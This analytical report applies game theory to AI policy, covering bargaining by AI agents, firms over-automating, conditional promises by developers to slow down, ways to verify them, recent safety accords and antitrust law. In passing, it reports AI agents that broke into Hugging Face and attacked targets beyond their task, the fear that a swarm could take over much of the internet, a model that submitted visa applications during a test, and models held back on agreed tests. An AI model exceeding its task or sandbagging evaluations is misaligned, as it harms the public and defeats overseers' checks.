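The economist Ronald Coase argued that people can settle conflicts like these themselves if bargaining costs nothing. Galiani, in *AI at Your Side*, gives the example of a rancher whose cattle damage a neighbour's crops. Keeping three animals instead of five would save the two of them $150 overall. If bargaining costs nothing, they will agree on three whether or not the rancher is legally liable for the damage. The law affects only who pays whom. If bargaining costs $200, which is more than they would save, they won't make a deal. The rancher will then keep three animals if liable for the damage and five if not.

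AI agents could make such deals much cheaper. *The Coasean Singularity?* takes its name from this idea. In a plan for a research programme at the UK agency ARIA, Obadia (2026) says AI is "collapsing" the costs of finding partners, negotiating and enforcing agreements. Krier also argues for bargaining through AI in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*. Agents can hold many negotiations at once and continue them for months, because they don't use up their users' time.

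The idea works best when few people are involved. Tomašev and colleagues imagine two assistants trying to book the same holiday accommodation. One lets the other have it in return for a payment, which its user can spend on something that matters more to them. Both users can be better off, and neither has to know that the other exists.

A deal is harder to reach in the booking service with 1,000 users. If the other 999 each paid 0.005 points, half of what they each lose from one sender's extra requests, they could give that sender almost 5 points to stop. The sender would give up only 2.99, so everyone would gain. No person would spend even a minute arranging such a deal, but an agent might do so with almost no effort. However, the users would still face a public goods game. The deal needs only about 600 payers, so each user would rather leave the paying to others, and the deal fails if too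 many do.

Payments for restraint also invite abuse. A user who never wanted to send extra requests could threaten to send them and collect the money, and someone with 100 fake accounts could collect it 100 times. Charging senders for the harm they cause would avoid this, but someone would have to set the rule and check who is sending what. Agents may also hide their users' preferences to get a better price, as Shahidi and colleagues note.

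There is little evidence on how AI bargaining affects other people. In *Choose Your Agent*, people who could have used an AI delegate but chose not to did slightly better than people in groups without AI. The difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.054), and it may partly reflect which people turned the delegate down.

Contests are even harder to settle by bargaining. The ten applicants would all gain from an agreement not to use the writing tool, but each would then gain $62 by secretly using it. Their agents could negotiate the agreement in seconds, but they would also need a way to check that everyone kept it. The employer, who might have learned more from letters written by hand, would have to join the deal or rely on the applicants to make it. New applicants could arrive after the others had signed. Easy negotiation could also make the flood worse if every jobseeker's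 agent could open talks with every employer at once.

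## Why firms may automate more than is good for them

Firms that deploy AI can also hurt one another by laying off each other's customers. In February 2026 the payments company Block cut nearly half of its 10,000 jobs, and its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, predicted that most companies would reach the same conclusion within a year. A firm that replaces workers with AI saves their wages, but when those workers spend less, other firms lose sales too. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue in *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) that this can lead firms to lay off more people than is good for their own profits.

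### Who bears the lost sales

Their model has N identical firms in one industry. Each firm has many tasks and decides what share of them to move from workers to AI. The following example uses their illustrative figures, with the wage set at $100 per task:

- AI does a task for $30, so each automated task saves $70.
- Workers spend half their income on the industry's products. Owners spend none of their profits there.
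- Workers who lose their jobs recover 30% of the lost income from new work, benefits or other sources. The other $70 is gone, so the industry loses $35 in sales.
- Some tasks are harder to hand over. The set-up cost is zero for the easiest task and rises steadily to $100 for the hardest.

The firms split the industry's sales equally, so a firm that automates a task bears only $35/N of the loss. It goes on automating until the set-up cost of the next task uses up the rest of the saving:

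share automated = (saving − lost sales/N) / highest set-up cost.

If the firms chose together to maximise their total profit, they would count all the lost sales:

best share for the firms = (saving − lost sales) / highest set-up cost.

A result below 0 means no automation, and one above 1 means full automation. Here the best share is (70 − 35)/100, or 35%. The table shows what happens when each firm chooses for itself, with dollar figures averaged over all tasks.

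| Number of firms | Share automated | Change in profit per task | Workers' income per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | +$6.13 | $75.50 |
| 2 | 52.5% | +$4.59 | $63.25 |
| 7 | 65% | +$1.63 | $54.50 |
| Very many | 70% | $0 | $51.00 |

With very many firms, lost sales and set-up costs cancel the whole saving from automation. Owners are no better off than if nobody had automated, and workers lose nearly half their income. A single firm stops automating at 35% because it bears all the lost sales. But output is fixed in this version of the model, so a monopolist can't push up prices by selling less, and the result isn't a general case for monopoly.

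Each firm's choice is a dominant strategy. In the two-firm case, a firm loses $17.50 in sales for every task its rival automates, and it can't prevent that loss. Automating one more of its own tasks still saves it $70 and reduces its sales by $17.50. It therefore does best to automate 52.5% of its tasks whether its rival automates everything or nothing, and foreseeing the fall in demand doesn't change that.

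### When the game is a strict prisoner's dilemma

If AI costs nothing to set up, firms automate either every task or none. The game is then a prisoner's dilemma when the saving is larger than one firm's share of the lost sales but smaller than the total. Suppose there are two firms and AI costs $80 per task, so that it saves only $20. Compared with no automation, the payoffs per task are:

- T (automating alone) = 20 − 17.50 = $2.50
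- R (neither automates) = $0
- P (both automate) = 20 − 35 = −$15
- S (only the rival automates) = −$17.50

Both firms replace all their workers and lose $15 per task.

If the price of AI then falls to $30, T rises to $52.50 and P to $35. Both firms now prefer mutual automation to mutual restraint, so the game becomes deadlock. Every worker still loses their job, but the firms would no longer gain from agreeing not to automate. The strict dilemma therefore arises only when AI is somewhat cheaper than people, but not much cheaper. In this example, that means between $65 and $82.50 per task.

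### More rivals and better AI

Competition makes this problem worse, although economists usually expect it to make firms serve their customers better. With more competitors, the lost sales are spread over more firms, so each has less reason to limit its automation. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas therefore expect the problem to be worst in industries with many small competitors, rather than those dominated by a few technology giants.

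Cheaper AI raises the share of tasks that firms automate and the share that would be best for them by the same amount, so the gap doesn't widen as long as both shares are between 0% and 100%. AI that produces more than a worker widens the gap, because a firm that automates more than its rivals then has more to sell and takes a larger part of the industry's revenue. When all firms automate more, these gains cancel out. Suppose each task in the seven-firm example brings in $200 before automation, and AI produces 10% more per task than a worker. Each firm then automates about 79% of its tasks instead of 65%, while the best share for the firms stays at 35%.

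### Remedies that don't change the choice

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas test six remedies. The table applies them to the seven-firm example.

| Remedy | Share automated | Best share for the firms |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 35% |
| Basic income for everyone | 65% | 35% |
| Tax on profits | 65% | 35% |
| Workers receive half of profits | 64% | 35% |
| Retraining doubles the income that laid-off workers recover, to 60% | 67% | 50% |
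| Six of the seven firms agree to hold back | 40% for members, 65% for the outsider | 35% |
| Tax of $30 per automated task | 35% | 35% |

A basic income goes to everyone, employed or not. It raises total spending by the same amount however many people a firm lays off, so it doesn't affect the firm's decision about layoffs. It could make matters worse by drawing more firms into the industry. The newsletter Forward Future praises the paper's core idea but objects that its conclusion about basic income rests on a flawed assumption. According to the paper's latest version, the result doesn't apply to every way of designing the payments. Payments only to people who have lost their jobs, for example, replace lost income and so reduce the harm from each layoff.

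A 20% tax on profits, for example, does not stop firms from automating too much, because the choice that gives a firm the highest profit before tax also gives it the highest profit after tax.

Giving workers a share of profits returns some money to the industry's customers, but the firms would still automate 61% of tasks even if workers received all the profits. No firm would share its profits voluntarily, because workers would spend half of each dollar it gave them in the industry, and the firm would get back a seventh of that half, or about 7 cents.

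Retraining narrows the gap from 30 percentage points to 17, almost entirely by making automation less harmful, though firms automate slightly more than before. If laid-off workers recovered all their income, the gap would disappear, and if they moved to better-paid jobs, firms would automate too little. Stronger unions could have a similar effect to retraining by winning severance pay. The Economic Policy Institute's *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers* argues that raising workers' bargaining power is the best AI policy, though it focuses on weak wage growth rather than lost sales.

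An agreement among the firms would target the right decision but be hard to keep. If all seven held automation to 35%, one that secretly went to 65% would earn another $4.50 per task. Repeated dealings can sometimes sustain such an agreement, as in the games at the start of the report. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas doubt that they would here, because rivals can't easily see how much a firm has automated, and firms can't easily reverse automation once they have paid for it.

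### A tax on each automated task

A Pigouvian tax, equal to the harm that a choice imposes on others, is the remedy that works in the model. With seven firms, each bears $5 of the $35 in lost sales, so the tax is the other $30. A firm then gains $70 − $30 − $5 = $35 from a task before set-up costs, and it stops automating at 35%.

Whether the firms would welcome the tax depends on how the government uses the revenue. The tax raises $10.50 per task, averaged over all tasks. If the government kept this money, profits would be $4.38 per task lower than with no automation, whereas without the tax they would be $1.63 higher. Owners gain from the tax only if the government returns the money in a way that doesn't depend on how much each firm automates. Profits are then $6.13 per task higher than with no automation. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think it would be more natural to spend the revenue on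 laid-off workers. Successful retraining would reduce the harm from each layoff and allow a lower tax later.

The government would also have to count automated tasks. The paper suggests using payroll and purchasing records, which could show that a company had replaced its call centre but would show much less about a company that had used AI from its first day. If AI keeps becoming more productive, the tax has to rise as well, to offset each firm's attempt to take revenue from the others. If AI becomes so cheap and easy to install that full automation is best for the firms' joint profits, there is no excess automation for the tax to correct. In that case, the paper recommends a basic income paid for by a tax on profits.

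If only one country taxed automation, its firms could move the work abroad. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest international coordination or border charges like those some governments apply to carbon. Foreign competition also weakens a voluntary pact, because an agreement among all the firms in one country still leaves out their rivals abroad. Exporters have even less reason to limit automation, since few of the workers they lay off are their customers.

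### Where the lost spending goes

The model works only if some of the laid-off workers' spending disappears from the industry. A few days before the paper's first version, Economic Forces' *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories* (2026) criticized a more dramatic version of this idea, a scenario from the investment research firm Citrini Research in which AI layoffs cause an economic crisis by 2028. The newsletter replied that every dollar of output is somebody's income. When wages fall and profits rise, owners spend part of the extra money and save the rest, and their savings pay for investment such as data centres. Automation also lowers prices, which leaves customers with more to spend on other things.

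Prices fall in the model, but Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas count the fall only as a loss to firms. In the seven-firm example, the industry produces as much as before, and revenue per task drops from $200 to about $177, so customers get the same goods for 11% less. Workers who have lost 45% of their income are still worse off, but people with other sources of income gain. The paper's totals for profits and workers' income leave out that gain, so they overstate the loss to society as a whole. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that their measure understates the benefit to consumers when AI also produces more than a worker.

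New jobs can also bring the spending back. Economic Forces points out that the number of bank tellers rose after cash machines arrived, because branches became cheaper to run and banks opened more of them. It also argues that people will always have a comparative advantage in something, so even if AI is better at everything, it makes sense to leave people the work where AI's lead is smallest. That argument suggests that people will have jobs, but not that the jobs will pay well. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas answer with research showing that workers displaced in the past had large and lasting drops in earnings. Lower wages could also discourage automation by making people cheaper to employ, but in the model they close the gap completely only if they fall to the cost of AI.

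Owners' spending narrows the gap but doesn't close it. If owners spent half their profits in the industry, the seven firms would automate 61% of tasks instead of 65%. The paper argues that rich owners are more likely to buy luxuries or financial assets than more groceries, and that a maker of cheap goods can't quickly switch to luxuries. This explains why some firms lose sales, but not why sales should fall across the whole economy, because a dollar that leaves one industry can support jobs in another.

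When owners save part of their gains from automation, interest rates normally fall until other people borrow and spend the extra savings. Demand then moves elsewhere in the economy instead of falling, and the case for the tax disappears. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas accept this but reply that the loss is real if interest rates are already near zero and can't fall far enough, or if laid-off workers can't borrow to tide themselves over. Their model has no interest rates, so it can't show how large the loss would be in either case. The case for an automation tax is therefore much stronger in a deep slump than in an ordinary year.

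Other economists reach different results by changing the problems firms face. *Training Your Replacement* (Gans and Landry, 2026) studies a firm whose AI has to learn from the workers it will replace. Those workers can obstruct the training, so the firm has to pay them more to cooperate, and it may train AI more slowly and adopt it less often than is efficient. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme scenario in which nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed by 2030 and labour's share of income falls from 60% to 45%, yet the US economy grows by 15% a year. Total income is ample in that scenario, and the problem is how it is distributed.

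### The labour market in 2026

By late 2026, layoffs had not reached the scale that the argument requires. *人工智能正在改变美国经济增长与就业的关系* (余, 2026), a commentary in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, summarizes the main US figures. Employers announced about 617,000 job cuts between January and October, 44% fewer than a year earlier. They gave AI as a reason for about 121,000 of them, or nearly 20%. In October, employers added 165,000 jobs and unemployment was 4.1%.

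Economic Forces puts the US workforce at 160 million, so the job cuts blamed on AI come to less than 0.1% of it. Even if none of the people who lost those jobs found new work, the effect on national spending would be hard to detect. The count excludes jobs that firms never advertised because AI could do them, but it may include cuts that firms would have made anyway.

A more specific sign of over-automation, according to Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, is falling profits in an industry that is laying off large numbers of people, since ordinary cost-cutting should raise profits. The best-known cases of 2026 don't show this pattern. Meta's revenue in the third quarter was 26% higher than a year earlier, with 15% fewer employees, and Microsoft's revenue rose by 19% after its workforce had shrunk for the first time in a decade. But these companies are a poor test because they are large and sell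 AI or advertising to the whole economy. Customer support and software services would be better tests, because many firms in those industries are adopting similar tools at once. The paper describes its result as a structural vulnerability rather than a diagnosis of a current crisis.

The clearest effect so far is on young workers. Fortune (2026) reports a Stanford finding that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI has fallen by 16% relative to others since ChatGPT appeared. Employment of older workers in the exposed occupations held steady or grew, according to SIEPR, a Stanford research institute. The investment firm a16z replies that entry-level jobs have increased where AI assists workers instead of replacing them. A Cleveland Fed study links higher unemployment in exposed occupations mainly to the difficulty of finding a new job.

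This pattern may point to a different way firms can harm one another. In *The Broken Job Ladder* (Zhang, 2026), junior employees learn judgement by doing routine work that AI can do more cheaply. A firm that trains juniors anyway may lose them to a rival that pays nothing for their training. Each firm therefore hires too few juniors, and eventually all of them run short of experienced staff. This can happen without a fall in consumer spending. The figures on young workers fit this account, but they would look the same if AI had taken over some junior tasks and no shortage followed. It will take years to tell which is happening.

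## Promises that depend on rivals, and how they can be checked

An agreement to limit automation is hard to keep when no firm can see how much the others have automated. AI developers that want to slow down together have the same problem. A partial solution is a conditional commitment, a promise that binds a developer only if named rivals make the same promise or behave in the same way. The simplest is a promise to slow down if a rival does.

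### What the condition changes

Suppose two developers each choose whether to slow down or race for the next year. As in the earlier examples, each gets 2 if both slow down and 1 if both race. If only one slows down, it gets 0 and the one that races gets 1.5 in a stag hunt or 3 in a prisoner's dilemma. Now suppose each developer can sign a promise to slow down that takes effect only if the other signs too.

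| What the developer does | Rival signs and keeps its promise | Rival refuses and races |
|---|---|---|
| Slows down whatever the rival does | 2 | 0 |
| Signs and keeps its promise | 2 | 1 |
| Refuses and races | 1 | 1 |
| Signs and secretly races, in a stag hunt | 1.5 | 1 |
| Signs and secretly races, in a prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 1 |

Signing a conditional promise to slow down is safer than slowing down unconditionally, because if the rival refuses to sign, the developer can race too and get a payoff of 1 instead of 0. In a stag hunt, a developer that has signed has reason to keep its promise, since cheating would lower its payoff from 2 to 1.5. In a prisoner's dilemma, cheating would raise its payoff by 1, so the developers need a way to detect and penalize cheating.

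A signature doesn't show which of these games the rival thinks it is playing, because a rival that plans to cheat would sign too. If the rival then races in secret, the honest developer gets 0. Without checks, a developer in this stag hunt must still be at least two-thirds sure that its rival will slow down, the same confidence it needed before either signed.

Checks lower the confidence a developer needs in its rival. Suppose the payoffs build up evenly over the year, and each developer discovers any cheating after three months and races for the other nine. The honest developer then gets 0.75 instead of 0. In the prisoner's dilemma, the cheater gets 1.5, less than the 2 it would have got by keeping its promise. Each developer now does best to keep its promise if it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that its rival will, so the dilemma has become a stag hunt. In the original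 stag hunt, the required confidence falls from 67% to 22%.

Cheating in the prisoner's dilemma earns as much as honesty if it takes six months to discover, and more if it takes longer. These figures leave out any lead the cheater keeps after its rival speeds up. Such a lead is why hidden progress was so damaging in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

Where rivals can't respond in time, cheating has to be deterred by a fine or some other loss. Cheating for the whole year gains a developer 1, so if the chance of getting caught is 25%, the penalty must be more than 4, which is twice what an honest developer earns in the year.

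### Waiting until enough have signed

With more than two developers, each may hesitate to sign first. An assurance contract removes the risk of signing first by binding nobody until signatures reach a threshold. The next table applies two thresholds to the ten-player public goods game from the start of the report, in which each player gets 1 if nobody holds back and 2 if everyone does.

| Other players who sign | Threshold of six: sign | Threshold of six: refuse | Threshold of ten: sign | Threshold of ten: refuse |
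|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 6 | 1.4 | 2.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 9 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 2.0 | 1.0 |

If the contract takes effect only when all ten players sign, signing can never make a player worse off. Nobody can free-ride, because a single refusal cancels the contract for everyone. Bova and colleagues propose this version for promises to share AI profits. Developers then have reason to join whenever they prefer everyone joining to no one joining. But one developer with different preferences can block the deal.

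With a threshold of six, the agreement still takes effect if four players refuse, but players compete to be among those four. A player gains by signing only if exactly five others have signed. If six already have, a seventh gets 1.4 by signing and 2.2 by staying out.

In 1998 the economist Alexander Tabarrok suggested adding a small bonus, which the organiser pays to everyone who signed if the contract misses its threshold. With a threshold of ten and a bonus of 0.1, a player gets 1.1 by signing a contract that fails and 2 by signing one that succeeds, while a player who refuses gets 1. Signing is then a dominant strategy, and if everyone signs, the organiser pays no bonus.

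An assurance contract solves only the problem of getting started. Once it takes effect, each signatory would still gain 0.8 by secretly breaking it.

### Who has promised what

The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026 asked the US government to help create a deal. They could not bind their companies, so they were not making a conditional commitment. Axios reported that the signatories came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and that Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording. Anthropic had called in June for a globally coordinated way to pause development.

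OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was open to companies slowing down before any such deal. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes his hope that voluntary slowdowns will "become commonplace until shared safety bars are established". Pachocki thought no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue at full speed for much longer.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic published the most detailed plan, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), on 12 September. He defined pacing as giving companies enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators enough time to confirm that they had done so. Training would continue. He argued for acting now because AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and because the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July had behaved like a devoted collective, attacking targets unrelated to their task. He feared that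 a similar swarm could take over much of the internet within six to twelve months.

He says he didn't support a pause in 2023 because the models of that time were too weak to deceive people or act coherently on their own, so researchers could have learned little from them about those dangers. Researchers have plenty to study in current models, and he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

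The plan has three steps, which need not happen in order:

- **Embedded evaluators:** Each frontier developer gives an outside team lasting access like that of an employee.
- **Democratic coordination:** Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
- **Global coordination:** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

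Amodei committed Anthropic to the first step, admitting evaluators, whatever its rivals do, but the second and third steps depend on others. This order makes sense given the games above, because Anthropic gives up much less by admitting evaluators than by slowing down alone, and doing so lets rivals see whether it would keep a later promise.

ABC News reported that Amodei described several levels of agreement for the third step. The easiest would ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. A harder one would require tests before release, perhaps through a global standards body. The hardest would set a speed limit on AI that improves itself. Amodei compared this limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side able to deter the other.

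Altman agreed that developers needed to pace frontier development and said that OpenAI would match the promise on evaluators (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). He also welcomed federal safety standards, but said OpenAI didn't have to wait for them or for an exemption from competition law. Elon Musk posted only "Dario is right", which commits xAI to nothing. Google, whose AI laboratory Demis Hassabis runs, joined a White House accord on safety controls later that month, but the accord does not limit the speed of development.

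These statements therefore share a general wish to slow down, and two companies also promised to let evaluators in. Neither Altman nor Musk specified a pace or said which rivals would have to agree before his company was committed to it. Anthropic's safety policy comes closer to a true conditional commitment, since it promises a delay if every competitor with a highly capable model has contained the risk.

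### Newcomers, outsiders and open models

An agreement among the leading companies could protect their position as well as the public. If they all slow down by the same proportion, their ranking stays the same. A requirement to house a team of evaluators is also a heavier burden for a company of 50 people than for one of 5,000. Amodei acknowledges that Anthropic's support for regulation has led to accusations of "regulatory capture", in which a company shapes rules to suit itself. He also writes that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice commercial advantage, which may reassure investors more than new competitors.

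The strength of this objection depends on the terms of the agreement. A limit on models above a certain capability level would hold back the leaders and leave smaller companies free to catch up, while rules that make every developer pay for the same checks would hold back smaller companies more. A deal that lets newcomers catch up is less self-serving but harder to sustain, because the leaders have more to lose by staying in it.

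Developers outside the deal limit how much time it can gain. As with a developer that pauses alone, each month of delay uses up a month of the signatories' lead over anyone who doesn't slow down. Signatories with a three-month lead would lose it in six months if they moved at half speed, or in three if they stopped. Either way, they would have delayed their next models by only three months.

In December, Sebastian Raschka estimated that the best open-weight model was roughly three months behind the best closed ones. Amodei wants to slow down by a year or two. If American companies agreed to slow down that much, they would fall behind unless developers outside the agreement also slowed down, perhaps because those developers rely on copying the leaders or can't get enough chips.

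Axios reported that American companies and officials fear losing the frontier to China for this reason. In an earlier essay, Amodei had argued that authoritarian countries would keep going if democratic ones slowed down, and that he saw no way to make them stop. In his September plan, he accepts that verification will be difficult but relies on partial agreements being possible.

A developer in any country can't recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, and evaluators inside the company can't see what others do with it. An agreement would have to cover such a model before its release.

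### What outsiders would have to see

A promise to slow down covers things that happen mostly inside companies. To check it, an outsider would need to know how large a company's current training runs are, what its unreleased models can do, whether it uses them to speed up its own research, and whether it has reported its safety tests honestly and in full. Three methods could provide parts of this information.

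| Method | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Training in progress, unreleased models and daily safety practice | Work at sites or in teams they can't enter |
| Periodic audits | Whether records, tests and controls match the company's promises | Changes between audits, and anything left out of the records |
| Monitoring of computing power | Large training runs, including undeclared ones | Progress from better methods, and training disguised as other work |

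Amodei wants the evaluators to check whether a company follows its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as finished models. For this work he suggests organisations such as METR, which measures what AI systems can do. Constantin says Anthropic would give its evaluators desks, badges, company laptops and the right to publish what they find. The right to publish matters because rivals can't respond to a breach that evaluators must keep secret.

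Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, relays a New York Times report that OpenAI staff raised concerns about the security of the company's models months before the Hugging Face breach. Executives pressed for faster testing, and the company did not carry out appropriate security checks. Evaluators working alongside those staff could have heard the concerns at the time, while an auditor who looked only at finished test reports might not have learned of them.

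Amodei cites banking as a precedent, since government supervisors sometimes work inside banks. But those supervisors can call on a regulator with legal powers. An evaluator invited by a company can report a problem but can't order a fix, and the company may be able to withdraw the invitation. Evaluators who depend on a company for access or payment may also hesitate to publish a damaging finding.

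Audits take less access but miss more violations. Suppose an auditor examines one in five of the training runs on a company's list, chosen at random. A company that breaks its promise in one run has a 20% chance of getting caught, and a company that breaks it in five has a 67% chance. But sampling from the list can't find a run the company left off it.

Monitoring computing power could help find such runs. The largest occupy many thousands of chips for weeks and use a lot of electricity, so records from data centres and cloud providers could show that a company used far more computing power than it declared. It is harder to tell from those records what the chips were doing. A company might disguise training as work for customers, or split a run among several sites.

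Computing power is also an imperfect measure of pace. If AI finds ways to train a better model with the same chips, a company can stay within a limit on computing and still speed up. A company could also get around limits based on test scores by holding back a model's performance on the agreed tests. Signatories would probably need several measures, and evaluators who understand the work well enough to notice when a measure stops being useful.

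The evaluators would also have to tell other signatories whether each company was keeping to the deal. They could protect trade secrets by confirming only that a company was within the agreed limit. If evaluators worked only at Anthropic and OpenAI, they could not confirm this for xAI, Google or Meta.

It is unclear whether the evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI promised have started work. Altman said in September that he would share more soon. The White House accord has a looser requirement, that the two companies hire an external auditor, and in early December they still had until the end of the year to meet it.

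### The White House accord

President Trump announced the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The name refers to AI in general, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, explain. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed it. (The government's December statement lists SpaceX in place of xAI.)

In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) sums up the terms of the one-page document as "Press ahead, project optimism and *police yourselves*". According to Basu, the document calls for "four layers of controls and auditing". Companies are to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, give the staff responsible enough authority, bring in outside evaluators and have an independent board committee review progress.

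Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the government announced no way to enforce it, as Duball reported. Amodei and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg both described it as a start. The accord mentions possible future laws or regulations, though Trump continued to oppose federal legislation and Congress had reached no agreement. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued that only legal liability, regulation and changing the race itself would reduce the danger.

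The accord is not a conditional commitment, because it doesn't release a company from its promises if a rival breaks the same ones, or give the other companies an agreed way to respond. It could still help make a later conditional promise believable, if the auditors learn enough and can tell others.

The original text set no dates, but on 3 December officials and the six companies agreed on some (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By 31 December, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to hold a meeting of the board committee.

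These deadlines are easier to check than the original promises, but a company could meet them without becoming much safer. It has to hire an auditor by the end of December, but it has no deadline for finishing an audit. The controls are meant to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the controls are to cover "critical areas", which the government has not defined. A company that misses a deadline faces no stated penalty.

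Officials can still apply political pressure. In October, the task force overseeing the accord warned companies that it would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Its first case involved an Anthropic model that had submitted visa applications during a test. The task force also plans a system for developers to warn the government early about breaches and other problems, but it discussed no new laws or rules at its first official meeting. Companies therefore have some reason to avoid embarrassing the government, but they cannot know what would happen to a rival that did.

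### The Paris Call and earlier promises

Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. The signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but not Google, Meta, the United States or China. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), they promised outside testing "where appropriate" and said they would share alerts about serious incidents. They set no deadlines or common limits on risk.

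With terms this loose, the other signatories would find it hard to show that a company had broken its word. A company can skip an outside test and say that one wasn't appropriate. The promise to share alerts is more useful, because each company can learn from another's failure without having to trust its rivals' intentions.

In 2023, 15 American companies made voluntary commitments to the Biden administration, and Apple joined them in 2024. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024) called these commitments "cornerstones of responsible AI innovation". They included testing models for security before release and protecting model weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy a model.

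*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored the 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. The average score was 52%, and OpenAI's was the highest at 83%. For protecting model weights, the average was only 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. A company may have good security that it doesn't describe in public, so the scores are a better measure of what outsiders could confirm than of what companies did. But a company whose promise depends on its rivals' precautions gets little assurance from precautions it can't confirm.

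Companies have also changed promises they wrote themselves, as Anthropic did with its 2023 pledge to pause. That pledge had no condition about rivals, so the company had to choose between keeping it on its own and abandoning it. A conditional pledge would have allowed Anthropic to continue without breaking its word, but would have protected the public only when rivals took part.

### Making the prize smaller

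Developers could also weaken the reason to race by signing a windfall clause, the profit-sharing promise that O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020. Signing costs almost nothing today because the promise covers only profits far beyond what any company now earns.

As Bova and colleagues show, the clause works by lowering e, the enmity between teams in *Racing to the Precipice*, which measures how bad losing is compared with a disaster. If the winner gives away a share τ of the prize, and each team values a donated dollar at v times a dollar that the winner keeps for itself, the teams behave as if their enmity were

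e × (1 − τ) / (1 − τ + τv).

The donated part is worth the same to a team whoever wins, so the teams compete only for the rest. The table uses the earlier example, with a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, and shows what happens if each team values a donated dollar at 60 cents.

| Share given away | Effective enmity | Chance of a safe outcome | Leader's expected payoff | Runner-up's expected payoff |
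|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50 | 40% | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 25% | 0.42 | 48% | 0.43 | 0.25 |
| 50% | 0.31 | 64% | 0.51 | 0.35 |
| 71% | 0.20 | 100% | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| 100% | 0 | 100% | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The leader does better by promising 71% of the prize than by promising nothing, even though it knows it will win. It keeps less of the prize but no longer has to cut safety to stay ahead. Promising more than 71% gives away more of the prize without adding safety.

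Bova and colleagues find that developers gain most from such a clause when the race is most dangerous. If developers sign before anyone knows who is ahead, the clause can in theory bring complete safety and still raise everyone's expected payoff. They also find that developers would rarely want to withdraw after learning one another's capabilities.

Whether developers would agree to donate part of the prize depends largely on how much they value the donations. If each valued a donated dollar at only 10 cents, a promise to give away half the prize would raise the chance of a safe outcome from 40% to just 44% and cut the leader's expected payoff from 0.40 to 0.24, so the leader would refuse. Developers are therefore more likely to agree if they can help choose which causes receive the money, although the public might choose different ones.

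A leader that is far enough ahead also has no reason to sign. With a lead of 0.5 instead of 0.2, it would take every precaution anyway. Giving away half the prize, and valuing that half at only 60% of what it would be worth to keep, would cut the leader's payoff from 1 to 0.8 without making anyone safer.

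## Competition law and agreements to slow down

An agreement among developers to slow down may also be illegal. Competition law (antitrust law in the United States) aims to keep rivals competing, and courts have long been suspicious of companies that agree to produce less or improve their products more slowly. In September 2026, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's xAI) over their public calls for slower AI development.

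### What the law forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, bans every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms. But they usually treat agreements to fix prices, divide up markets or restrict output as unlawful "per se", without considering the companies' reasons. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that courts could treat a coordinated pause as unlawful per se because it is, in form, an agreement to stop developing and releasing products.

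Courts sometimes look at the effects of such an agreement anyway, either because they have little experience with its type or because an industry can't offer its product without some cooperation. Sports teams, for example, have to agree on rules before they can sell a game. AI developers would find it hard to use that second argument for a pause, since they already sell models without agreeing on a pace. They could more easily argue that judges have never seen an agreement like theirs.

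Even if a court weighed the effects, it might not count safety among the benefits. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lower the quality of engineering and endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". The Act rests on the judgement that competition serves the public, so a defendant can't argue that competition is too dangerous for its industry.

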